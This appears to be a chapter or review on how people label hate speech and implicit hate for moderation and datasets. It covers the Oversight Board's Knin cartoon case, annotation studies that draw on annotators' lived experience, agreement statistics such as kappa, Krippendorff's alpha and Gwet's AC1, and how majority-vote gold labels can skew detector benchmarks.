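Moderation on large platforms is mostly prescriptive annotation, since reviewers apply the company's policy to posts that users report. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon *The Pied Piper*. The rats in it want a "pure rat country" and persecute the people of their town, until a piper lures them into a tractor and they disappear forever. The video never mentions Serbs, but the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision explains the local references that identify the rats:

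- The town is Knin instead of Hamelin. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the Croatian war of independence, and Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians.
- The piper comes from Čavoglave, a nearby village and the birthplace of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb war song.
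- Some Serbs fled on tractors, so people use tractors to humiliate and threaten them.
- The rats' favourite song commemorates Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serb forces in the Second World War.

The video had over 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times, mostly for hate speech. Reviewers examined it about 40 times and never found a violation, although all of them spoke Croatian. None passed it to Meta's specialist teams. After a certain number of such decisions, an automatic system began rejecting further reports without review.

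Meta reconsidered only when the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, took up the case. Meta's policy team first decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter, and removed it. The team later concluded that the video broke the letter too. The Board agreed that it was hate speech and overturned the original decision to leave it up.

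The Board inferred that reviewers thought the policy required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. This is plausible because Meta told reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to assess intent, and even its policy team at first assumed that the wording didn't cover attacks on groups identified only by implication.

But the published record contains no explanation from the reviewers. Some may have missed the references, since a Croatian speaker may not know what a tractor means in this context, although comments under the video show that viewers understood it. Others may have understood the video and not minded its message. The figure of 40 counts decisions, so fewer than 40 reviewers may have made them. If Meta had asked reviewers to write down whom the rats represented, as the annotators for *Social Bias Frames* wrote down implied stereotypes, it could at least have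 distinguished those who missed the references from those who understood them.

The Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers that implicit references to protected groups also break the rule if people would reasonably understand them. Meta accepted this only in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, undertaking to remove implicit hate speech if a reviewer escalates it and Meta can reasonably understand the user's intent. It gave the example of a picture of a neo-Nazi rally with the caption "wow", which could express admiration or horror. Meta's *Community Standards* now state that the company may remove implicit content when additional context makes the violation reasonably clear.

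This policy limits what anyone can learn from ordinary reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who recognises an implied insult may still have to leave the post up unless a specialist takes over, so "no violation" doesn't mean the reviewer thought the post was harmless. All 40 decisions on the Knin video were the same, so they would pass any test of agreement, but Meta later said that all 40 were wrong.

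### Talking about experience before labelling

Some researchers would rather draw out annotators' different perspectives than suppress them. For *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 104 people in the United States and Canada labelled ambiguous posts. Sixty of them first took part in a conversation about their own lives, a stage the researchers call AXLE. The other 44 labelled the posts without having this conversation.

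Each of the 30 posts had to meet four criteria. It had to pass as an ordinary remark about policy, culture or facts. People with direct experience of the targeted group had to be likely to see a different meaning in it, not just feel more strongly about the same meaning. It had to borrow its framing from communities that want to exclude the group. And it could not contain slurs, calls for harm or direct dehumanisation. One post reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Ten posts were about immigration, ten about religion and ten about gender, and each annotator labelled one of these sets.

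Annotators in the conversation group first read a short story about a dispute related to their posts, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. They then answered up to five questions from a language model about their background, such as where they grew up and their language, class and race. The model turned their answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which they could reopen while labelling. Everyone then rated the posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and explained each rating.

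The researchers measured how far the ratings for each post were spread out by their entropy:

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of annotators who chose rating *k*. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same rating and 2.32 bits if the five ratings are equally common.

| Measure | With conversation | Without conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
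| Average entropy per post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Alpha, all posts | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Alpha, immigration | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Alpha, religion | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| Alpha, gender | 0.031 | 0.130 |

After the conversation, annotators rated the posts as more harmful on average and disagreed more. For posts about gender, disagreement rose even though the average harm rating hardly changed. Entropy increased from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so some annotators must have moved towards "harmful" and others towards "not harmful".

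The entropy result is better evidence of increased disagreement than the alphas. The alphas are close to zero in both groups, and for immigration, the topic with the most annotators, they indicate less disagreement with the conversation than without it. Entropy calculated from few ratings tends to be too low, and the immigration posts had 36 annotators with the conversation but only 20 without it. A rough correction suggests that this imbalance accounts for only about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit difference.

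The researchers also recruited half of the annotators for having relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion, and the other half for lacking it. Those with experience felt that the posts were more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. Calculated from the published averages, the mean ratings were about 3.04 for those with experience and 2.91 for those without. With 52 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

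The selection was also crude. For the gender posts, the group meant to lack relevant experience consisted of 12 heterosexual men, two of whom reported direct personal experience of the topic. Recruiting by experience alone had no clear effect here, but this doesn't show that experience is irrelevant.

It is also unclear why the conversation changed the ratings. People who have just discussed their lives for ten minutes in a study about lived experience may guess that they are supposed to find hidden harm. The ratings spread out after the conversation, and the researchers argue that such guessing would have made them converge. But guessing would also spread the ratings out if only some people guessed, or if only some went along with their guess.

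Annotators in the comparison group also didn't read a story or have a conversation about another topic. The story about religion describes people flooding a bakery's page with hostile reviews because it celebrated a minority's holiday. Reading it could make annotators more alert to hostility even if they didn't recall any experiences of their own.

Annotators' written explanations are some evidence that the conversation did more than this. In a sample of 240 explanations, 50.8 per cent of those from the conversation group drew on the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 20.8 per cent of those from the other group. Some annotators used their background to justify a lower harm rating. But the form invited everyone to mention their identity or experience, and those in the conversation group could consult a ready-made account of theirs.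 Two of the 12 people sampled from that group ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

Using a language model as the interviewer can also introduce errors into the first-person accounts. The researchers compared 12 accounts with the conversations they were based on, and five contained something the conversation didn't support. Annotators could review their accounts, but some may still have labelled posts while looking at a slightly inaccurate description of their own lives.

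Finally, the posts were synthetic, and the researchers chose them because people from different backgrounds were likely to disagree about them. The effects would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. The immigration posts also served as a pilot, so the researchers were still adjusting the interview while they collected more than half of the data.

### Reflecting on a judgement

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim but a different method, called reflexive annotating. Annotators examine and describe how their social position and experience shape each judgement. Thirty crowd workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty product advertisement. Afterwards they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged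 each with the relevant parts of their identity and wrote a short explanation.

Because participants gave a rating before they explained it, Arzberger and colleagues could see some of them change their minds. One woman called the job advertisement "very fair" but then realised that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual applicants. *Activating the Annotator* has no ratings from before the conversation, so it can't show who changed their view. Arzberger and colleagues don't report how many people revised a judgement, however. They also had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether explaining the rating made the difference, since someone who read the advertisement twice might have noticed the same problem.

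The explanations can also show differences that a rating would not show. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. Other participants admitted that they knew little about disability or the experiences of ethnic minorities. Knowing this would help a team decide how much weight to give their labels on those subjects.

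Some people found the task unpleasant. In follow-up interviews with five participants, one described painful childhood memories and another felt guilty about having benefited from being White. Others put in very little effort. One man's entire explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to withdraw from a demanding task, although workers who wanted to finish quickly could also have written them. Requiring everyone to reflect on their identity will therefore produce some empty explanations, and a team that treats every explanation as evidence of how people judged the text will misread its data.

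## Measuring agreement between annotators

Researchers use statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha to judge whether labels are reliable, meaning that other annotators, or the same ones on another day, would produce roughly the same labels. But these statistics also depend on how common hateful posts are, which posts the researchers chose and whose labels they pooled.

### From percentage agreement to Krippendorff's alpha

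Percentage agreement is the share of posts to which two annotators gave the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers average it over all pairs. The measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that occurs by chance. Two people who each label 10 per cent of posts hateful at random will, on average, agree on 82 per cent of all posts (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82), mostly because both choose "not hateful".

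Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed percentage agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement to expect by chance. If the annotators label shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the posts hateful, then

P<sub>e</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

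Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less. It works for two annotators who have labelled the same posts. A weighted version counts labels that are close on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same first formula but allows any number of annotators. For a post with *n* labels, of which *n*<sub>j</sub> are in category *j*, the share of annotator pairs that agree is

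P<sub>i</sub> = Σ *n*<sub>j</sub>(*n*<sub>j</sub> − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If three annotators split two to one on a post, agreement on that post is 1/3, since only one of the three pairs agrees. Observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, is the average of these values over all posts. Chance agreement is P<sub>e</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>j</sub>², where *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of all labels in category *j*. Every post needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different posts.

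Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two labels of the same post, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Researchers can choose how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For a five-point harm scale, they might square the difference, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

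| Measure | Annotators | Posts with missing labels | Ordered categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses whichever pairs exist | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | In the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes, if a post has at least two labels | Yes |

For complete yes-or-no labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa have nearly the same value. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) show that they differ only by a small-sample correction, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.

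Alpha for two annotators is not quite equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, treats it as such. Alpha pools the annotators' label frequencies, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. If one annotator labels 50 of 100 posts discriminatory and the other labels only 30 of those 50, kappa is 0.60 and alpha is 0.59. The gap grows as the annotators differ more in strictness. Unlike the Rasch model, none of these coefficients estimates strictness separately.

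### When hateful posts are rare

Suppose two annotators label two sets of 1,000 posts and agree on 80 per cent of the posts in each set. Hateful and harmless posts are about equally common in the first set, while most posts in the second are harmless. In both sets, each annotator labels 100 posts hateful that the other does not.

| | Balanced set | Mostly harmless set |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it hateful | 400 | 20 |
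| Both label it not hateful | 400 | 780 |
| They disagree | 200 | 200 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 50% | 78.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the mostly harmless set, each annotator labels 120 posts hateful, so P<sub>e</sub> = 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789 and κ = (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.05. Both annotators label the same 20 posts hateful, compared with about 14 if they had assigned their labels at random.

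Many researchers find it paradoxical that kappa can be so low when annotators agree on four posts out of five. Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two categories is

P<sub>e</sub> = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the average share of posts that annotators label hateful. This term can never exceed 0.5 and gets smaller as a label gets rarer. Here it is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.211, so AC1 = (0.80 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211) ≈ 0.75. *SLAyiNG* is one dataset whose makers chose this measure: *SLAyiNG* (2025) covers queer slang and uses AC1 as a primary metric because its labels are very unbalanced.

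Whether 0.05 or 0.75 better describes the agreement depends on what the labels are for. A team building a detector wants to know which posts are hateful, and the annotators hardly agree on that. When one labels a post hateful, the other does so only 17 per cent of the time (20 out of 120). Two detectors, each trained on one annotator's labels, would learn to flag mostly different posts. For this purpose, the kappa of 0.05 describes the agreement much better.

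Agreement that something is absent is also valuable in some tasks. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers who go through a checklist of possible defects and rightly leave almost every box empty. A platform that wants to be sure it isn't removing harmless posts might care about the 780 posts that both annotators cleared.

Even then, AC1 is easy to misread, because it can be well above zero when annotators label at random. Two people who each label 12 per cent of posts hateful without reading them will agree on 78.9 per cent, which gives an AC1 of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the annotators in the example, who read the posts. Menzner and Leidner therefore treat the coefficients as measures of different things. They recommend choosing one before seeing the results and reporting it with the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

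They also suggest measuring agreement on positive and negative labels separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of posts that both annotators labelled hateful, divided by the total number of hateful labels the two gave. It is 0.80 in the balanced set and 0.17 in the mostly harmless one. Negative agreement, calculated the same way from the harmless labels, is 0.80 in the balanced set and 0.89 in the mostly harmless one. Together, these two numbers describe the annotators' agreement better than either kappa or AC1.

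In *Social Bias Frames*, annotators judged whether a post's author might belong to the group the post was about, and they answered "yes" only about 5 per cent of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94 per cent of posts, but random answers with the same frequencies would have matched about 91 per cent of the time, and alpha was only 0.17. For a plain yes-or-no question, these rounded figures would give an alpha nearer 0.3, so the published value probably also depends on the "maybe" answers and on who skipped the question. The judgement is also subtle, as Sap and colleagues point out, and annotators could easily have disagreed about it even if members of the group had written half of the posts.

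Rarity is only part of the explanation. The same annotators also agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether posts were lewd, but alpha for that label was 0.62, even though they applied it to only 7.9 per cent of posts, which isn't much more often. They evidently agreed more on which posts were lewd than on which had ingroup authors, and this difference doesn't show up in percentage agreement.

Sometimes there are too few data for any agreement coefficient to be informative. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two researchers checked a language model's labels for posts about harms from AI. On one question, one researcher approved all 14 labels and the other approved 12, so they agreed on 12 of 14, with a kappa of 0.00 and an AC1 of 0.84. Rowe and colleagues take the AC1 as a sign of strong reliability, but the two researchers never found the same mistake,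 so there is no evidence that they would recognise the same mistakes.

### Two groups that agree only among themselves

Besides rare labels, another reason to distrust a single agreement figure is that it may combine groups with different standards. Suppose two groups of five annotators label the same 100 posts, and the members of each group agree perfectly with one another. The stricter group labels 50 posts discriminatory, and the more lenient group labels 30 of those 50.

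All ten annotators agree on 80 posts and split five to five on the other 20. On each disputed post, 25 of the 45 pairs of annotators disagree, so D<sub>o</sub> = 0.20 × 25/45 = 0.111. Overall, 40 per cent of the labels are "discriminatory", which makes D<sub>e</sub> about 0.480. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.111/0.480 ≈ 0.77.

None of these annotators made a mistake by their own group's standard, so more careful work wouldn't remove any of the disagreements. Many teams would still be pleased with 0.77 and attribute the remaining disagreement to occasional mistakes. The gold labels also depend on which group is in the majority. If the team adds one more member of the stricter group, the gold label for all 20 disputed posts becomes "discriminatory".

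To find such a split, researchers can compare annotators across groups. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa to do this:

κ<sub>x</sub> = 1 − *d*<sub>o</sub> / *d*<sub>e</sub>

Here *d*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between a label from one group and a label from the other for the same post. The chance term *d*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement when the two labels can come from any two posts. In the example, annotators from different groups disagree on 20 per cent of posts and would disagree on 50 per cent by chance, so κ<sub>x</sub> = 0.60. Wong and colleagues call this measure cross-replication reliability because they designed it to compare two runs of the same labelling task, which might differ in guidelines or in where the annotators live.

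Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged facial expressions in videos. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. A team that recruited in only one of these cities would not have seen that people in the other applied the word to different faces.

Agreement between two groups can be low because annotators disagree within each group, even if the groups see things similarly. On "awe", agreement between annotators in Mexico City and Budapest was just 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing the between-group figure, κ<sub>x</sub>, by the square root of the product of the two within-group figures. For awe the result is 0.69, so the cities were more alike than 0.08 suggests.

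In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) use a simpler ratio, the group association index, which divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. In the example with ten annotators, the index is 1.00/0.60 ≈ 1.67 for both groups. Davani and colleagues used the index to compare world regions.

### Who agreed about unsafe chatbot conversations

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. After they removed unreliable raters, 104 remained, all in the United States. Unusually, every rater had rated every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from differences in what they read. Raters checked each conversation for 16 possible problems, such as unfair bias or misinformation, and the researchers counted a conversation as unsafe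 for a rater who found at least one.

To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the figures. Grouping raters by age or gender alone produced no significant differences. Grouping them by race produced significant differences for Latino raters, and combining race with gender produced more.

| Raters | Number | Agreement within group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
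|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Latino raters, men and women | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All six indices were significant on their own, but only the one for White men stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute these men's cohesion to their preference for "safe", which they chose almost three times as often as "unsafe". But a shared preference for one answer shouldn't by itself raise a chance-corrected score, so the men must also have agreed to some extent about which conversations were unsafe.

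White women agreed less among themselves than with people outside their group, and so did Asian women. If this result holds up, a team could not get "the Asian women's view" by recruiting nine Asian women, because the nine here did not share one. Averages over all women also hide the difference between White women and Latina women.

The groups are small and their agreement scores are low, so one or two unusual annotators could change an index substantially. Under the combined safety label, two annotators also count as agreeing if one objected to bias and the other to misinformation. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that teams should prioritise diversity of race and gender for this kind of task. That seems sensible, but the evidence about any particular group is weak.

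Results from other datasets are another reason for caution. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, calculated the index for American political groups. For Democratic men it was 1.15 on comments from news channels' YouTube pages and 0.64 on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The two datasets had different raters and slightly different questions. The index evidently depends on the raters and the task, so a team can't assume that a group's value on one dataset will hold on another.

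### Usual values for hate and implicit hate

The largest recent dataset comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, in eight languages and from four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall and, among the languages, ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

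Each sample had only three annotators, so the differences in agreement may reflect those particular people and don't show that Turkish speakers have a clearer idea of hate speech. Agreement also varied within English, with a kappa of 0.42 for tweets from around the world and 0.64 for tweets from the United States.

The overall kappa of 0.50 is also a poor measure of agreement on hate. Only 0.29 per cent of the tweets were hateful, and offensive ones were far more common, so the figure must mainly reflect how well annotators agreed on what was offensive and what was neutral. The lead researcher later checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, so the final hate labels may be more consistent than the annotators' own. Two annotators then sorted the tweets labelled hateful into violent and non-violent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65.

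Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 report agreement for comparable judgements:

| Dataset | Judgement | Material | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAHateCheck | Hateful or not | Sentences written to be clear | 0.85 |
| GENDIS | Reference to gender, and its tone | YouTube comments | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| ParsHate | Hateful or not | Persian tweets | 0.69 |
| ParsHate | Implicit hate | Persian tweets | 0.51 |
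| Tonneau and colleagues | Hateful, offensive or neutral | A day's tweets | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| ModelCitizens | Toxic or not | Machine-written posts about groups | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| IYKYK | Report as hate speech or not | Posts with reclaimed slurs | −0.06 to 0.25 |

Agreement values between about 0.3 and 0.7 are common when people label hateful or toxic posts that were not chosen for being especially clear or difficult. When researchers choose posts for their ambiguity, agreement can fall close to zero, as in *Activating the Annotator*, where alpha was about 0.1.

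Too few figures exist for implicit hate to say what value is typical. The 0.51 in ParsHate comes from one team's three annotators. *Latent Hatred* (2021) allows a rough comparison because it reports the shares of unanimous and two-to-one votes, which imply that pairs of crowd workers agreed on about 62 per cent of tweets. If workers used the three labels equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, and kappa would be about 0.43. Uneven use would raise chance agreement, so kappa can't have been higher than that. If individual workers used the labels in the same proportions as the majority votes, kappa was only about 0.16.

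### Why 0.6 is not a pass mark

Researchers often describe such figures using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". By this scale, annotators agreed moderately on the tweets in the moderation study. Journals often expect at least 0.6. Social scientists who use alpha commonly ask for 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, which would rule out most of the datasets in the table.

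*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch had no data to support their boundaries and acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Their verbal labels also don't transfer to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1. In the earlier example, random labelling would have had an AC1 of 0.73, which counts as "substantial" agreement under those labels.

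A fixed threshold is even harder to defend for descriptive annotation, because a team that keeps retraining annotators until alpha reaches 0.6 will erase the differences in judgment it wanted to record. For prescriptive annotation, how much disagreement a team can tolerate depends on the consequences of a wrong label. A platform that suspends accounts needs more consistency than a researcher estimating whether hate speech rose after an election.

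These coefficients also describe individual annotators, whereas users of a dataset usually rely on several people's combined judgement. James points to work on "k-rater reliability", which addresses this. If annotators are interchangeable and their single-label reliability is *r*, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of the average of *k* labels:

R<sub>k</sub> = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

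In CREHate, each post has five labels from each country. Alpha within countries ranges from 0.34 to 0.46, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of about 0.72 to 0.81 for the average of the five labels. With enough annotators, even an alpha of 0.1 can produce a stable average. Adding annotators makes the result more repeatable but doesn't correct an error they share, and the formula fails if they come from groups with different standards.

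### Comparing figures from different datasets

The table of recent datasets can't be read as a ranking of annotators, with SEAHateCheck's as the best and IYKYK's as the worst. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose we know which posts are hateful, and two annotators each flag 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, making their mistakes independently.

| Hateful share of the posts | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa |
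|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 |

The annotators are equally good in every row. A team that searched for slurs might get results close to the first row, and one that sampled tweets at random might get results close to the last. The two teams would report very different kappas for the same quality of work. Percentage agreement rises as kappa falls, so switching to that simpler measure doesn't help.

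Agreement also depends on how difficult the text is to label. It rises when teams drop confusing sentences, as SEAHateCheck's team did, and falls when they look for insinuation. The way annotators reach the label matters too. In a pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), people who applied a legal definition directly had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. Another group answered a series of narrower questions, from which the researchers worked out whether each comment was hate speech, and reached 0.69.

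Fair comparisons use the same posts, as Röttger and colleagues did in their guidelines experiment. Wong and colleagues similarly recommend checking crowd work by giving a random part of the dataset to annotators the team trusts, then comparing agreement within each group and between them. Much closer agreement among the crowd than among the trusted annotators is also a warning sign, since the workers may have copied from one another or the instructions may have oversimplified the task.

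A confidence interval also helps, and James recommends always reporting one. But researchers usually calculate it by resampling the posts, which shows how much kappa would vary if the same annotators labelled other posts, not how much it would vary with different annotators. In a dataset with three annotators per country, the choice of annotators is often the greater source of uncertainty.

### The same annotator on another day

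These measures all compare different people, but researchers can also ask one person to label the same posts twice, without reminding them of their first answers, and calculate agreement between the two rounds. This helps to distinguish lasting differences of opinion from noise. If annotators have a kappa of 0.45 with each other and only 0.60 with themselves, their agreement with each other is about three quarters of what their own inconsistency allows. If their kappa with each other is still 0.45 but their kappa with themselves is 0.90, the ratio is one half, and much more of the disagreement must come from stable differences between them.

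Hardly anyone seems to have measured this for hate speech labels. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks, particularly for subjective tasks, but its researchers knew of no earlier hate speech project that had used them. The closest evidence is Joel Martinez's study of anti-immigrant tweets. People disagreed widely even though Martinez had excluded inconsistent raters, so carelessness can't have been the main reason.

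A related task suggests that annotators may not be very consistent. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, and less closely than the two annotators' new scores correlated with each other (0.68).

Perhaps both annotators had developed a better sense of the scale in the meantime. But the texts fell into bands of small, medium and large initial disagreement, so the researchers had apparently selected many of them because the first scores were far apart. Some of those gaps would have arisen by chance and been unlikely to recur, so the scores would move closer together in the second round even if neither annotator had learned anything. A team that wants to measure consistency in hate speech labels should therefore relabel a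 random sample of posts, not just the disputed ones.

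## How labelling bias enters benchmark scores

Suppose one in five people in an annotator pool would recognise a hostile local reference, such as the offer of a rope to Iran's clerics. A single annotator drawn from this pool has a 0.2 chance of labelling the post correctly. If three annotators vote, at least two of them have to recognise the reference, and the probability of that is

P = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

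With five annotators, at least three have to recognise the discrimination, and the probability of that drops to 0.058. The team pays for extra annotators to improve its labels, but they make the label for this post less likely to be correct.

| Share of the pool that recognises the reference | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
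| 40% | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 |

Adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to match what most of the pool would say. This makes the label more accurate if more than half of the pool would recognise the implicit reference, and less accurate if fewer than half would (Condorcet's jury theorem).

The calculation assumes that the team draws annotators at random for each post, that they decide independently, and that everyone who recognises the reference labels the post discriminatory. In ParsHate and GENDIS, where the same three people labelled all the posts from a country, the average chance of a correct label might be the same, but the errors would cluster. Most posts that refer to a particular piece of history would be labelled correctly if two of the three annotators knew it, and incorrectly if only one did.

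### How a benchmark can rank the worse detector first

A benchmark might contain 1,000 posts, 100 of which are discriminatory in a way that only people with local knowledge can see. With three annotators per post from the pool described above, about 10 of those 100 would get the label "discriminatory". Suppose two detectors each classify 90 per cent of the other 900 posts correctly, but one also catches all 100 posts that require local knowledge, while the other catches none of them.

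| | Catches all 100 | Catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the other 900 posts | 810 | 810 |
| Correct on the local posts, by gold label | 10 | 90 |
| **Score by gold label** | **82%** | **90%** |
| Correct on the local posts, by informed reading | 100 | 0 |
| **Score by informed reading** | **91%** | **81%** |

The detector with local knowledge scores eight points lower than the other detector on the benchmark, but would score ten points higher if informed readers had labelled the posts. To match the other detector's benchmark score, it would have to get 890 of the remaining 900 posts right, or about 99 per cent.

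The example uses extreme detectors and assumes that the gold labels on the other 900 posts are correct, that informed readers agree about the 100 local posts, and that the score is plain accuracy. If the detectors are otherwise equal, their order reverses whenever fewer than half of the local posts have the right gold label, but the size of the effect depends on the number of local posts. With 10 local posts instead of 100, the informed detector would lose by only 0.8 points, and slightly better performance on ordinary posts would make up for it.

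A similar reversal occurs with real labels. Lee and colleagues tested five language models from 2023 or earlier on CREHate, where each post has a separate majority label from each of five countries. GPT-4 came first whichever country's labels they used, but OPT came third by the American labels and last by those of each of the other four countries. On the 600 posts collected for their local content, OPT scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-3.5 by the American labels and 1.5 points lower by the Australian labels. The 1.5-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the change between the two results is harder to explain that way.

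A study of chatbot benchmarks suggests that the choice of annotators affects rankings less than it affects individual labels, at least when few models are compared. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers' and experts' judgements of which of two chatbot answers was better. On 2,885 comparisons where the members of each group all agreed with one another, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. The ranking of the six chatbots was still the same for both groups, because the differences mostly cancelled out.

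Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Switching groups typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points, which matters more when competitors are close together. Jha estimates that the switch would change at least one ranking position with probability 0.28 among six models, 0.86 among ten and over 0.99 among twenty. For these estimates, Jha assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their shifts are independent. In the example with local posts, the differences don't cancel, because every mislabelled post counts against the same detector.

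### Following stereotypes from annotators to detectors

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) looked for bias in individual annotators, in a finished dataset and in detectors trained on that dataset. It used a theory from social psychology that people stereotype groups mainly by warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability).

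In the first study, 857 American adults rated the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on eight-point scales. They then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, which earlier annotators had disagreed about. For each extra point of competence participants credited to a group, they gave 3 per cent more hate labels to posts about it, or about 23 per cent more over the whole scale. Their odds of disagreeing with others about those posts were also about 25 per cent lower per point. (The paper's formula for disagreement counts the people a participant agreed with, presumably by mistake, as otherwise the result would be reversed.) Warmth had no significant effect.

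The second study examined the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts. The annotators had not been asked about their own stereotypes, so the researchers estimated society's stereotypes from word vectors, which represent words by the contexts they appear in. They counted a group as stereotypically competent if its name tended to appear in similar contexts to words for competence.

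Annotators again disagreed less about posts on groups with higher competence scores. But these posts were less likely to get the hate label, whereas in the first study they were more likely to get it. Posts about a group that scored 0.1 higher on competence had about 54 per cent lower odds of getting the hate label. The highest group score was 0.22.

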